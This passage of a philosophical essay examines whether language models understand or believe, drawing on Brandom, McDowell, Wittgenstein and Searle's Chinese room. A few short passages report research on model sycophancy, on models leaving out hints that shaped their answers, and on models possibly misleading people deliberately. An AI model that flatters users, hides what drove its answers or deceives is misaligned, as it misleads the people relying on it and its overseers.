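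Critics of language models often call them "stochastic parrots". Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* refers to the paper of that name by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who argued that models remix patterns in text without understanding it. The comparison is poor by Brandom's test. If a user tells a present-day model that a tie is scarlet, the model will normally say that the tie is red and that it isn't green. A model that receives only text can't respond to red things, as Brandom's parrot does, but neither can a blind person, who may still know what "red" means.

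Inferentialists therefore have a reason to be generous to language models. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Defend Inferentialist Semantics?*, think that such systems are forcing philosophers to give up a human-centred view of language, and they look to Brandom for a replacement. The most ambitious proposal concerns Brandom's distinction between sentience and sapience. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, explains sentience as the conscious, purposeful responsiveness of animals, and sapience as the ability to grasp contents that stand in inferential relations. Most philosophers assume that sapience requires sentience, but Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) for the suggestion that it may not.

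If understanding "red" means mastering what follows from it and what it excludes, as inferentialism holds, a system could learn this from text. Seeing or feeling anything would be a separate ability. The objection that understanding also involves perception and action doesn't apply to every system, since many models now accept images too, and agents built on them act through other programs.

The defence depends on what "mastering" means. Models have a good deal of mastery if it means drawing the right conclusions, but if it means being bound by those conclusions, the quality of a model's answers isn't enough to show whether the model has it.

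### Fitting a pattern and following a rule

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons", the article Sambrotta comments on, argues that language models don't understand language because they don't take part in the practices that give words their meaning. Sambrotta agrees, and his main argument is that models fit rules without following them. A planet's orbit fits a law of physics, but the planet isn't following the law and can't break it by mistake.

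The distinction comes from Wittgenstein. He imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the rule "add 2", but they fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that" equally well, so his record alone can't make 1,004 a mistake. Brandom calls the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly "regularism", and rejects it because any finite stretch of behaviour is regular in many different ways. Having a formula in mind wouldn't solve the problem, because the pupil could apply the formula in the odd way too, and giving him a second rule for applying the first starts a regress like the Tortoise's. Brandom argues that the difference between right and wrong continuations belongs to a social practice, in which people treat one another's answers as correct or incorrect.

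On Sambrotta's account, a model learns only statistical regularities in how words occur together. Later training on human ratings adjusts these regularities, but they remain statistical. By contrast, when adults correct a child, they treat her as having made a claim she has to answer for. Models offer reasons, respond to challenges and take claims back, but he calls this simulation because the same behaviour could come from a system that isn't bound by anything.

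The obvious reply is that the argument applies to people as well. John's brain cells respond to other cells in regular ways, and his finite past uses of "green" fit many rules. If nothing that works by regularities can follow a rule, he can't follow one either.

Brandom can say that the rule comes from the people who correct John, not from anything inside John, but their corrections are also a finite series of acts. Suppose everyone in a town wrote 1,004 after 1,000 when adding 2, and corrected anyone who wrote 1,002. The whole town could be wrong only if something besides its corrections decided what is right. Brandom accepts that nobody can construct the difference between right and wrong out of regular behaviour, even a whole community's. He treats commitments as basic and describes the practice in terms of them.

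This defends John's commitments, but it weakens the case against language models. A scientist could describe everything John says as a set of regularities, but that description would leave out his commitments. So being able to describe a model in the same way doesn't show that it has no commitments. Sambrotta's two papers are also hard to reconcile here. In the earlier one, Sambrotta argues that following a rule is not a matter of inner representations, in a person or in a computer. If so, the statistical nature of a model's internal processes can't count as evidence that it doesn't follow rules. Othello-GPT also showed that the training target doesn't determine which rules a system ends up with.

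Applying a rule and continuing a pattern also lead to different behaviour. Suppose a librarian tells a model that books of more than 500 pages go on the bottom shelf, then lists where twelve books are now, three of them in the wrong place. A system that only continued the pattern in the list would sometimes put a long book on a high shelf, and nothing in the pattern would make any entry a mistake. A model that picks out the three misplaced books is using the rule to judge the examples. Sambrotta would say that no performance of this kind proves that a system responds to a norm as a norm. He may be right, but then his objection is about whether models have the standing of speakers who must answer for what they say, and no longer about how they handle rules.

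### Can a model assert anything?

Asserting something, in the ordinary sense, means committing oneself to its truth. Sambrotta considers several ways a language model might do this or come close to it.

A model might assert things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does for a city council. One reply is that in typical conversations the model speaks for no identifiable person or organisation. That is plausible when a model explains the French Revolution to a student. But if a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a transfer is free, the customer will hold the bank to it, and the bank can't easily say that nobody made the claim.

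Another proposal is that models make "proto-assertions", like a small child learning to talk. Sambrotta objects that a child is partly sensitive to the norms of inference, whereas a model is sensitive to statistics about words. This objection relies on the contrast between statistics and rules, which the earlier reply about people put in doubt.

He is most sympathetic to the idea that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating a model's output as if a responsible speaker had produced it, much as children pretend a tree stump is a bear. He calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitment that an assertion involves. But someone who asks a model when the last train leaves isn't pretending, since she will go to the station at that time and complain that the answer was wrong if the train has gone.

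Other philosophers argue that models assert nothing because they have no intentions. Asserting is an action, and people act to achieve something. A doctor can misread a test result or deliberately misreport it, but on this argument a machine can only work properly or malfunction. This view of machines now needs more defence, since Smith, Chughtai and Nanda take seriously the possibility that a model might deliberately mislead someone, though they found clear cases hard to identify. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* also argues from a lack of intentions, and reaches the stronger conclusion in its title. It rejects the reply, close to an inferentialist's, that relations between concepts could supply the missing meaning, but accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs, as a forester does from tree rings.

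Brandom's theory gives intentions a smaller part than that of the philosopher H. P. Grice, who explained what speakers mean in terms of what they intend their hearers to think or do. On Brandom's account, John was committed to the tie's not being blue whether or not he had thought about blue. Piwek suggests using this account as an alternative to Grice's to ask whether conversational models are speakers. He notes that even Grice didn't want to fill all our talk with "complicated psychological occurrences", and adds that a user's request or a developer's hidden instructions might in any case be enough to give a model goals.

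Even if we set aside the question of intentions, not every model counts as a speaker. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau observes that a model can refer to something successfully and still say false or unstable things about it, so he turns from reference to commitment and accountability. For example, a model may talk about Paris, and not merely the word "Paris", but say one thing about the city now and the opposite a minute later. If it does this without withdrawing either claim, it has committed itself to very little.

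### Taking part and being used

People can bring something into a conversation even though it does not take part. If Anna reads the label on a tie and says, "It says silk", she may hold the manufacturer to that claim, but not the label. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes language models similarly. A model's outputs lead people to keep score by attributing commitments to it and looking for contradictions, but the model does not keep score.

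According to Belshaw, Wolfendale agrees with the critics that present systems have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but denies that their outputs are meaningless. Most people who talk about black holes or bowel cancer rely on experts for much of what their words mean, and a model trained on human language may pick up some of that meaning too. Wolfendale compares the outputs to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who intended it, but people can still understand it, question it and trace where it came from.

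The comparison explains how a sentence can have a place in the practice when nobody takes responsibility for it. But a rumour can't respond when someone questions it, and a model often can. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. An abstract by Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, from norm-responsibility, the ability to own one's commitments and be accountable for them. According to Leighton, language models have advanced norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility, so they are genuine participants without being responsible speakers.

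Putting a model with a camera in John's place makes it easier to see how much this leaves out. The model tells Anna that the tie is green, and Tom explains about the lights. A capable model might withdraw its claim, warn Anna about the jacket and suggest checking the other ties. If Tom later said that the lights made no difference to colours, it might point out that he had said the opposite. It would then be keeping score on Tom as well as on itself, at least for the length of the conversation, and it would be hard to maintain that models never do so.

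We need experiments to find out whether real models consistently behave like this. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies Brandom's standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Under that standard, a speaker loses entitlement to a claim when an incompatible one comes up, and then has to repair or withdraw it. An answer that reads well on its own is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to challenge it with both a good objection and a bad one. A model that took back "green" whenever a customer frowned would be no better at tracking entitlement than one that never took it back. Caution is warranted because models in experiments have given way to users who claimed expertise, and have failed to mention hints that changed their answers.

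John and the model differ more when Anna returns the next day with the tie and a complaint. John has to answer for what he told her. A model in a new conversation may have no record of having told her anything, and she will probably complain to the shop's owner. If the speaker was the instance that ran during yesterday's conversation, it no longer exists. A saved transcript would let today's instance acknowledge the claim, but the owner would still have to decide whether that instance had inherited a commitment or was only reading about one.

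Sambrotta notes that *Nature* and two publishing standards associations refused to accept ChatGPT as an author because it cannot take responsibility for its work, but allowed that it could contribute to the science. He thinks these judgments are inconsistent, since taking responsibility for what one says is part of understanding it. He also argues that we can't hold today's machines responsible, because they can't suffer or enjoy anything and so can't appreciate punishment or reward.

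That sets a rather high standard for holding someone to a claim. Nobody punishes John for being wrong about the tie. Anna just stops taking his word about colours until he shows he can allow for the lights. A model can lose people's trust in the same way, and it can respond by checking the lights before it names a colour. Sambrotta could reply that John also minds losing Anna's trust. Anna may be glad that he does, but she only needs him to correct the claim and be more careful next time.

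### Two towns with the same model

If belief is a standing that speakers have with one another, it may seem that people could give a model beliefs just by treating it differently. Imagine two towns whose shops all use the same model. In the first, the shopkeepers save everything the model tells customers, give it that record each morning and send it any complaints. In the second, they treat its answers like printed labels and handle complaints themselves. If such treatment were enough for belief, the model would have beliefs in the first town and none in the second.

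But it can't be enough, because the first town could do all this for the parrot. Its people could write down every squawk and read the complaints aloud to it. They would be making a mistake, because the parrot can't recognise an objection or withdraw a claim. The standing therefore depends partly on what a system can do. Research on the inside of language models is still relevant to belief under Brandom's theory, because it can help to show whether a model has these abilities or only appears to have them.

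It is less clear that recognition by others is necessary. Courts have at times refused to hear whole classes of people as witnesses, but those people still had beliefs about what they had seen. Brandom can explain this, because they made claims and answered for them among themselves. Nobody treats the model in the second town as a speaker. If its abilities were exactly the same in both towns, a representationalist would say that its beliefs were the same too. A strict follower of Brandom would have to say that it has no beliefs in the second town, although it could have had them.

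## The wolf that acquires reason: mechanism and second nature

McDowell agrees with Brandom that nobody becomes a thinker alone, but he gives other people a different role, which is to bring a child up until she can recognise reasons. She then has that ability, which he calls a "second nature", whether or not anyone treats her as a speaker. He uses the idea to explain how an animal made of flesh and nerves can respond to reasons, and a similar question comes up about machines.

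### A wolf that can ask why

In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), a response to the moral philosopher Philippa Foot, McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. An ordinary wolf joins the pack's hunt because that comes naturally to it. The rational wolf may feel the same pull, but it can also think of alternatives, such as hanging back while the others bring down the prey and then taking a share of the meat. So it can step back from its impulse and ask whether it should join in.

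Telling the wolf that wolves need to hunt together wouldn't settle whether it should join the hunt. That is a fact about the species, like the fact that human beings have 32 teeth, which is true even though many people have fewer. The wolf could accept it and still ask what reason it has to hunt with the others today. There may be a good reason, but the question is no longer settled by the wolf's nature.

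Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being arational from being irrational. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply and the person fails to meet them. An ordinary wolf that lags behind may go hungry, but it hasn't reasoned badly, because it can't do that until it acquires reason.

The wolf's question is about what to do. For belief, the counterpart of an impulse is the way things appear. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to differ in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer but doesn't believe it is.

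### How an experience can be a reason

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell asks how experience can give anyone a reason to believe something. Pietroski (1996), reviewing the book, gives the example of Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson looking at the same scene. Only Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim. His reasons are that the victim's skin has certain marks and that snake bites leave such marks. Both reasons are beliefs, but if we ask why he believes the skin is marked, he can only answer that he sees it.

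Suppose that when Holmes sees the marks, light reaches his eyes and sets off signals in his nerves, and nothing more happens. Those events could cause a belief, but a nerve signal isn't a claim that the skin is marked, so it can't support the belief as a premise supports a conclusion. Sellars attacked the idea that such events can justify beliefs, and called it the Myth of the Given. McDowell says that they would give Holmes an excuse but not a justification, because being blameless for a belief that the world forced on him doesn't give him a reason for it.

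Davidson concluded that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. On his view, experience causes Holmes to believe that the skin is marked, and Holmes is justified in believing it because it fits with the rest of what he believes. McDowell objects that nothing outside Holmes's beliefs would then have any rational bearing on them. On Wright's account of the objection in *Human Nature?*, the main worry is that states the world merely caused wouldn't be about the skin, or about anything else, rather than that all of Holmes's beliefs might be false, which Davidson had a separate argument to exclude.

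McDowell thinks philosophers swing between these two positions because both assume that experience has no content. He thinks it does. Holmes's experience already presents the skin as marked, using the same concepts he would use to judge that it is marked. He can't choose how the skin looks, but he can decide whether to trust his eyes.

People can also criticise the concepts that shape their experiences. McDowell gives an example in his replies to critics in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000). A man who used to see certain women as witches is disillusioned by the Salem witch trials. He may now blame himself for those experiences, even though he had no control over them at the time.

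If experience draws on concepts, then infants and animals that lack concepts can't have experiences of the kind we have. Wright finds this hardest to accept in the case of pain, since we ordinarily think a creature can be in pain without the concept of pain. He suggests that McDowell could make the weaker claim that an infant might have exactly the experience Holmes has, but that the experience would justify a belief only for someone who has the concepts to take it as showing marked skin. Wright also doubts that a belief based on sight always needs a particular experience to justify it. It may be enough that Holmes justifiably takes his eyesight to be working well.

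A model that accepts images faces the same problem. It starts from numbers for the brightness and colour of each point, which are no more claims than nerve signals are. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active both when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and when the model received a picture of it. So a picture can produce a state that the model also uses to process sentences. This resembles McDowell's idea that perception draws on the capacities we use in judgment, but he would also want the model to be able to treat a picture as a reason for a belief, and sometimes to reject it as a bad one.

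A tester could look for this with an altered version of the Müller-Lyer illusion in which one line really is twice as long as the other. A model that answers "They are equal, because this is a famous illusion" is repeating what people usually write about such pictures, not correcting an appearance. The evidence would be better if the model got both versions right and measured the lines when it had a tool to do so.

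### Reasons can be causes

McDowell uses "the realm of law" to mean nature as the sciences explain it, by natural laws. He thinks modern philosophers are tempted to treat this as the whole of nature, which leaves them with two unattractive views of reasons. "Bald naturalism" tries to explain reasons in the terms of natural science. "Rampant platonism" puts reasons outside nature and credits us with a mysterious ability to detect them. McDowell avoids the choice by denying that all of nature is intelligible in the same way. A belief can be part of nature even though we make sense of it by giving reasons rather than citing laws.

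Wright criticises much of the book but has similar doubts about bald naturalism. Scientists might discover which states of Holmes's brain are his beliefs about the marks and the snake. He argues that someone would still have to show that describing what those states cause can replace saying that one belief supports the other.

McDowell is not contrasting beliefs that have causes with beliefs that don't. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that reasons are causes. Suppose a man has two reasons to visit his aunt: she is ill, and he wants to borrow money. If he goes only for the money, her illness is a reason to go but not the reason he goes. Davidson explains the difference by saying that the wish for money causes him to go and the thought of her illness does not.

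McDowell accepts that reasons can be causes. According to *Cogito and Homo sapiens*, a chapter of a thesis on his work, this is why he contrasts the space of reasons with the realm of law and objects, rather than with causal relations, as Richard Rorty does. McDowell says that an event falls under a law only when we describe it in a certain way, so a doctor's account of Holmes's nerve cells and Watson's account of Holmes's reasons can both be true of the same event.

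He says less about how a reason causes a belief if not through a law. *Self-Determining Subjectivity*, the epilogue of the same thesis, is sympathetic to McDowell but finds that he mostly explains what such causation is not. He is also unsure whether every event falls under some law, as Davidson believed. If all our actions fall under laws, he asks, how could our being able to describe them in another way make them free? The simplest answer would be that only some events fall under laws, but he admits that he would then have to explain how the two kinds of event are related, especially since laws plausibly govern the machinery that enables us to act and think.

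### "It is only a mechanism"

People often argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only does arithmetic. The argument needs a general premise:

- Laws or fixed rules govern everything that happens inside a language model.
- Nothing has beliefs if laws or fixed rules govern everything that happens inside it.
- So no language model has beliefs.

As far as anyone knows, the cells in Holmes's brain obey the laws of physics and chemistry, so the second premise would mean that he has no beliefs either. Appealing to chance in the brain doesn't help, because a random event isn't a reason, and the programs that run language models usually pick words partly at random too.

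A critic could say instead that some human thoughts fall under no law, while everything in a computer is designed to follow laws. This would restore the difference between people and models, but the critic would need evidence that thinking departs from the laws that brain cells follow. McDowell offers no such evidence, and a philosopher who takes Davidson's view would not expect to find any.

McDowell's distinction between enabling and constitutive questions shows more exactly where the argument goes wrong. An enabling question is about what makes it possible for a creature to do something, and a constitutive question is about what doing it consists in. A neurologist might discover what enables a chess player to see that she can force checkmate, but to know what she has seen, we need only the position on the board and the rules of chess.

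*Cogito and Homo sapiens* uses the distinction to answer a 1998 criticism of McDowell by Paul Bartha and Steven Savitt. They argued that second nature involves physical interaction with our surroundings, so it must belong to the realm of law as well as to the space of reasons, and that the two therefore cannot be as different as McDowell says. The thesis replies that perceiving and reasoning need not consist in the physical processes that enable them.

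An engineer's account of a language model likewise explains what enables it to produce its answers. A critic who calls the model "only" a mechanism implies that no description of it in terms of reasons is also true. The arithmetic doesn't show this, so the critic is assuming what the argument was supposed to prove. The distinction doesn't show that the model has beliefs either. A thermostat is also a mechanism, so we need some other ground for thinking that a system's mechanism enables it to respond to reasons.

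*A Second Naturalization for a Second Nature* argues that the two kinds of question aren't independent, and that we can't predict how scientific discoveries will change our understanding of ourselves. Some of the cases already described support this. If we found that a friend's every remark came from a table like the one in Block's imaginary machine, we would have to reconsider what she believed. When researchers traced a model's 0.8 back to the answer its user had suggested, this discovery about its mechanism changed which reasons anyone could credit to the model. So finding out which mechanism a system is may count against its having beliefs, even though the fact that it is a mechanism doesn't. John Searle makes a different objection, that brains have causal powers which no program has merely by being a program.

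### What upbringing is supposed to explain

McDowell models second nature on Aristotle's account of how people become good. A decent upbringing shapes what a child notices and cares about, until she sees a friend's trouble as a reason to help. She doesn't infer this from facts about what her species needs. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism", McDowell says that her practical intellect doesn't control her character "from outside", because it is part of what her character has become. The rational wolf would need an upbringing of this kind, because it couldn't answer its question from facts about wolves alone.

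McDowell extends the model from ethics to reasons of every kind and makes learning a language central to it. He describes a language as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". Human beings are born able to acquire this second nature, so having it is not supernatural.

Not every second nature involves reasons. McDowell points out in his replies that rolling over on command can become second nature to a dog, and that we understand this in the same way as we understand the dog's chasing a squirrel. He also accepts that vices, like virtues, are second nature to the people who have them. Someone's upbringing can therefore leave them badly wrong about what is a reason for what.

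Wright doubts that the appeal to upbringing works. A rampant platonist could agree that an ordinary education is all it takes, and add that the education awakens a supernatural ability. *Cogito and Homo sapiens* concedes that McDowell can't refute this, but says that he never meant to, and only offers a more satisfying alternative, as most philosophers do in response to extreme scepticism. But this won't help the person Wright has in mind, who wonders how demands of reason could exist in the natural world at all, because telling her that people learn about reasons at home and at school doesn't explain how.

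Pietroski questions how much upbringing contributes. Children go through puberty only if they have enough to eat, but their genes largely determine what happens. Perhaps they also come to understand reasons mainly because of a genetic programme that begins at a certain age. McDowell later used the same comparison, saying that puberty and coming to respond to reasons are both part of "the normal maturation of human beings". That is enough to show, as he wants to, that nothing supernatural is involved. But nobody teaches a child to go through puberty, so the comparison makes it harder to see what teaching adds.

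Pietroski also finds the appeal to language unhelpful, because learning a language, as McDowell understands it, already includes coming to know what is a reason for what. The claim that children become rational by learning a language is therefore circular. Forman (2008), in *Autonomy as Second Nature*, goes further and argues that the Aristotelian model makes it more puzzling how anyone could acquire rational abilities.

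McDowell doesn't say which part of an upbringing makes a child responsive to reasons, so an engineer can't check whether a model's training includes it. For the same reason, his view doesn't justify the claim that only a human upbringing could have this effect.

### A child and a model that call a whale a fish

Suppose a four-year-old says that a whale is a fish. Her father tells her that it isn't, because whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. She may ask why that matters, or what it means for dolphins, and next week she may correct her brother. If a language model produces the same claim during training, a person gives it a low score, and the training then makes that claim less likely. In the simplest version, the model never receives the score as text, so it can't ask what was wrong, and the correction changes its answers without giving it a reason for them.

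Upbringing sometimes works in a similar way. A child who doesn't yet understand reasons can't learn to understand them by being given some, so the learning must start in another way. Wittgenstein wrote that we train children "to adopt a particular attitude towards a mistake in calculating", besides having them practise. And the girl remembers what her father said about whales because of changes in her brain that she knows nothing about.

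Training can also involve reasons. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises its own answer using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the rewritten version. The criticism is part of the text the model works from when it rewrites, so it could be a reason for the change. Pre-training also exposes a model to an enormous amount of human writing about what supports what, which is much of the store of wisdom that McDowell says a language contains. But the model gets this wisdom from a written record rather than by living among people who act on it.

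Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, offers a single account that could cover both cases. He argues that learning by reward and punishment is, like evolution, a process of selection. Behaviour that survives because of its effects acquires a function, which it can perform well or badly. What counts as performing it well depends on what does the selecting. Our taste for certain foods guided our ancestors towards nutritious ones, but in a changed environment the same taste can lead us to eat badly. If Macdonald is right, the training and tradition that McDowell describes might be ordinary natural processes, and the second nature they produce would be natural in the same sense.

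On Macdonald's account, the function of a model's answers depends on what its training rewards. If raters reward flattery, a flattering answer performs its function well even when it is false. Rewarding correct programs or proofs brings the function closer to getting things right. McDowell would reply that a rational creature can ask whether it ought to do what its training selected for, as the wolf that acquires reason asks whether it ought to hunt. Macdonald takes this reply seriously and suggests that the difference might lie in our ability to assess how we came by our beliefs, or in the freedom to choose that seems to go with it.

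Some animals appear to have a simple form of this ability. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture, waited, and on some trials let them choose between a memory test and a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they could tell when they had forgotten. Macdonald expects defenders of a purely scientific account to appeal to abilities like this, and Pietroski thinks that McDowell isn't entitled to assume that dogs and chimpanzees lack concepts. McDowell already grants that a cat is aware of its prey and knows things about its surroundings. He can reply that the monkeys were sensitive to how well they remembered but didn't ask whether their memory was a good reason to choose a picture. The same reply applies to a model that outputs "I don't know" more often when its answer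 would have been wrong, which is a useful ability but falls short of weighing evidence.

McDowell holds that a rational creature is always obliged to examine its own ways of thinking, and he borrows Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to repair his ship while at sea. A child can eventually reject some of what her parents taught her and raise her own children differently. A model might notice during a conversation that it tends to flatter people, and avoid doing so for the rest of that conversation. But its next conversation will begin with the same tendency unless it has saved a note or its developers have retrained it. Developers normally decide whether to retrain a model, so it can do only a small part of this revision itself.

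McDowell also doubts whether it makes sense to suppose that a creature might be born already at home in the space of reasons. Pietroski doesn't see why not. A trained model can be copied onto another computer, and the copy can immediately do whatever the original could. On Macdonald's view, history matters because two physically identical things can have different functions if they came about in different ways. The copy has the required history, since its parameters result from the same training. A model whose parameters matched the original's by chance would lack that history, though it would give the same answers.

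*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current language models already respond to reasons to some extent, and that a system can do so without always choosing the best action. It notes that in animals the ability to act comes before the ability to reason. A language model can write a detailed analysis of what to do and then do nothing, which the paper takes as proof that the two abilities are separable. This assumes that the written analysis is reasoning, which a sceptic would deny. But the comparison shows how little a model resembles the wolf, which was hungry and inclined to hunt long before it could ask whether it should. A model's nearest equivalent to such an impulse may be a tendency to continue a text in the most likely way.

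McDowell and Matthew Boyle, a philosopher who has developed McDowell's view, think that reason changes how a creature perceives and what it wants from the start. Boyle rejects what he calls an "additive" theory of rationality, which the story of the wolf can suggest, in which reason is an extra faculty that inspects impulses and otherwise leaves them unchanged. If he and McDowell are right, adding a second program that checks each answer and blocks the bad ones wouldn't give a system reason, because the first program would still produce answers as before. Training that changes how a model arrives at its first answer is a better candidate, but a model that has merely learned to avoid the answers a checker would block may behave the same way.

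## The Chinese room: can a process driven only by causes understand?

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle attacked the claim that a computer understands something just because it runs the right program. He had no doubt that a mechanism can think. He wrote that "only a machine could think", and he counted brains as machines.

In *The Chinese Room*, an extract from that article, Searle imagines sitting in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. Someone gives him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols by shape to those in the first. A third batch comes with rules for which symbols to pass out in return. The people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. His answers are as good as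 a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

The story and questions come from programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though this isn't stated in the story. Searle said the same argument would apply to any computer simulation of the mind. His argument applies equally to a language model, although the model learns its rules in training instead of getting them from a programmer.

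We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle argues that running a program doesn't guarantee understanding or, more generally, "intentionality", which means being about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, so if he is right, running a program isn't enough for having beliefs either.

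### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

Many critics answered that the man is only part of what runs the program. The whole system, including the rules and the paper, might understand Chinese although he doesn't, just as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

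But something can be true of a process inside the man without being true of the man. For example, a computer can run a program that imitates an older computer, and the imitated computer can run out of memory while the real one has plenty. So the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the process in his head understands anything. The example doesn't show that the process does understand, and Searle complained that his critics simply assumed it did.

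Our impression of the room may also depend on imagining a system that is much too small. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, which would take the man about 500 years at one operation per second. Speed may not matter in principle, but few of us can picture what such a system does well enough to be sure that it understands nothing.

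The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with things such as hamburgers. Searle answered that the reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself for understanding. He also imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Like his answer to the systems reply, this shows only that the man inside doesn't understand.

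The third reply imagines a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle pictured the man operating valves in a network of water pipes whose connections match, one for one, those between the speaker's nerve cells. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but leaves out whatever enables the brain to produce understanding, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. His critics can answer that some simulations do produce the real thing, since a machine that simulates adding 7 and 5 has added them. The disagreement is then about whether simulating understanding produces it, as with addition, or only models it, as with a storm.

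Searle took it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality. It followed trivially, he said, that anything else producing intentionality must have "causal powers equal to those of the brain". That is trivial if "equal" means only "enough to produce intentionality", but then a computer chip might have such powers too. If it means having the chemical powers of nerve cells, the conclusion doesn't follow. Flapping wings are enough to keep a bird in the air, but aeroplanes fly without them. Searle himself allowed that creatures made of other materials might think. So his argument, if it works, shows that the right program doesn't guarantee understanding, but it doesn't rule out that a computer running that program understands.

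### Two things the man lacks

The man in the room doesn't know what the symbols stand for. He also doesn't follow the story, so he can't see that a customer who storms out over a burnt hamburger probably hasn't eaten it. These two failings support different claims about machines, though people often treat them as one. One claim is that symbols have no meaning for a system that handles them only by their form. The other is that such a system understands nothing, because it never sees how the things it deals with are connected.

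Either failing can occur without the other. A pupil who repeats from a textbook that mass and energy are equivalent is using meaningful words but may understand almost none of the physics. Nobody can read the language of Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars understand its numbers well enough to check the sums on clay tablets without knowing what many of the words beside them mean.

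### The octopus and the telegraph

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a version of the first claim about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, retell their story. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how people use the word "tree" and can imitate either person well. Then one person invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't work out what the device is or how it behaves, because it has never been able to connect words with things.

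However, the octopus is short of information as well as contact. It has heard only two people making small talk, whereas a language model's training text includes many descriptions of catapults, levers and flying stones. Bender and Koller would answer that any amount of text is still only form. To assess that answer, we need to know what makes an internal state be about something, which the main theories of content try to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, and instead compare language models with those theories.

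On informational theories, a state can be about something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. The octopus's lack of direct contact doesn't rule this out, because information can travel through an indirect causal chain. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's states. A state can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm because falling pressure causes both. But tree rings carry information too, and they aren't beliefs, so carrying information can't be enough for belief.

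Structural theories add that the relations among a system's states must mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of zeros with a single 1 in each. After a few examples of 1s in the north or east of a grid, it could correctly describe others as being in the south or west. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual directions no longer applied, so it was probably not just repeating grids from its training. The experiment suggests that a system that has learned from text how directions relate to one another may need very little contact with the directions themselves to connect them with words, although a sceptic can object that a grid is only more text.

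Structure alone doesn't determine what a state is about, as Goldstein and Levinstein accept, because different things can have the same structure. Evolutionary theories try to settle this by looking at what a state is for. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept them because they helped toads catch flies. Macdonald argues that learning by reward and punishment is a similar process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue the same about training, and don't think it matters that mutations are random while the changes training makes aren't. It is harder to say what training selects a state to do. A state that helps a model predict sentences about catapults might have the function of tracking catapults, or only of tracking what people write about them. Biologists and philosophers have the same problem with the toad, whose state could be about flies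 or about small dark things.

On inferential-role theories, which resemble Brandom's account of "red", someone means *and* by "and" if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern, such as one whose lamp lights only when both of its switches are on. The pattern is a rule about statements only if A and B are already statements. This is a good objection to explaining all meaning by such patterns, but a defender can combine them with one of the other theories.

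Goldstein and Levinstein also describe work by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. So a system that receives only a process's outputs can form something like a hypothesis about what produces them, as the octopus would have to do with the catapult.

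These theories explain how a state can be about something, but Searle wanted to know whether it means anything *to the system*. The Chinese story in his room is about a hamburger because of the people who wrote it, yet the man in the room still doesn't understand it. The theories apply better to internal states that guide what a system does next than to the marks on the man's paper. If meaning something to the system requires more than guiding what it does, such as a conscious sense of what the symbols mean, then no theory of this kind can explain it, for a brain or for a computer.

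### "A bat is stuck in the window"

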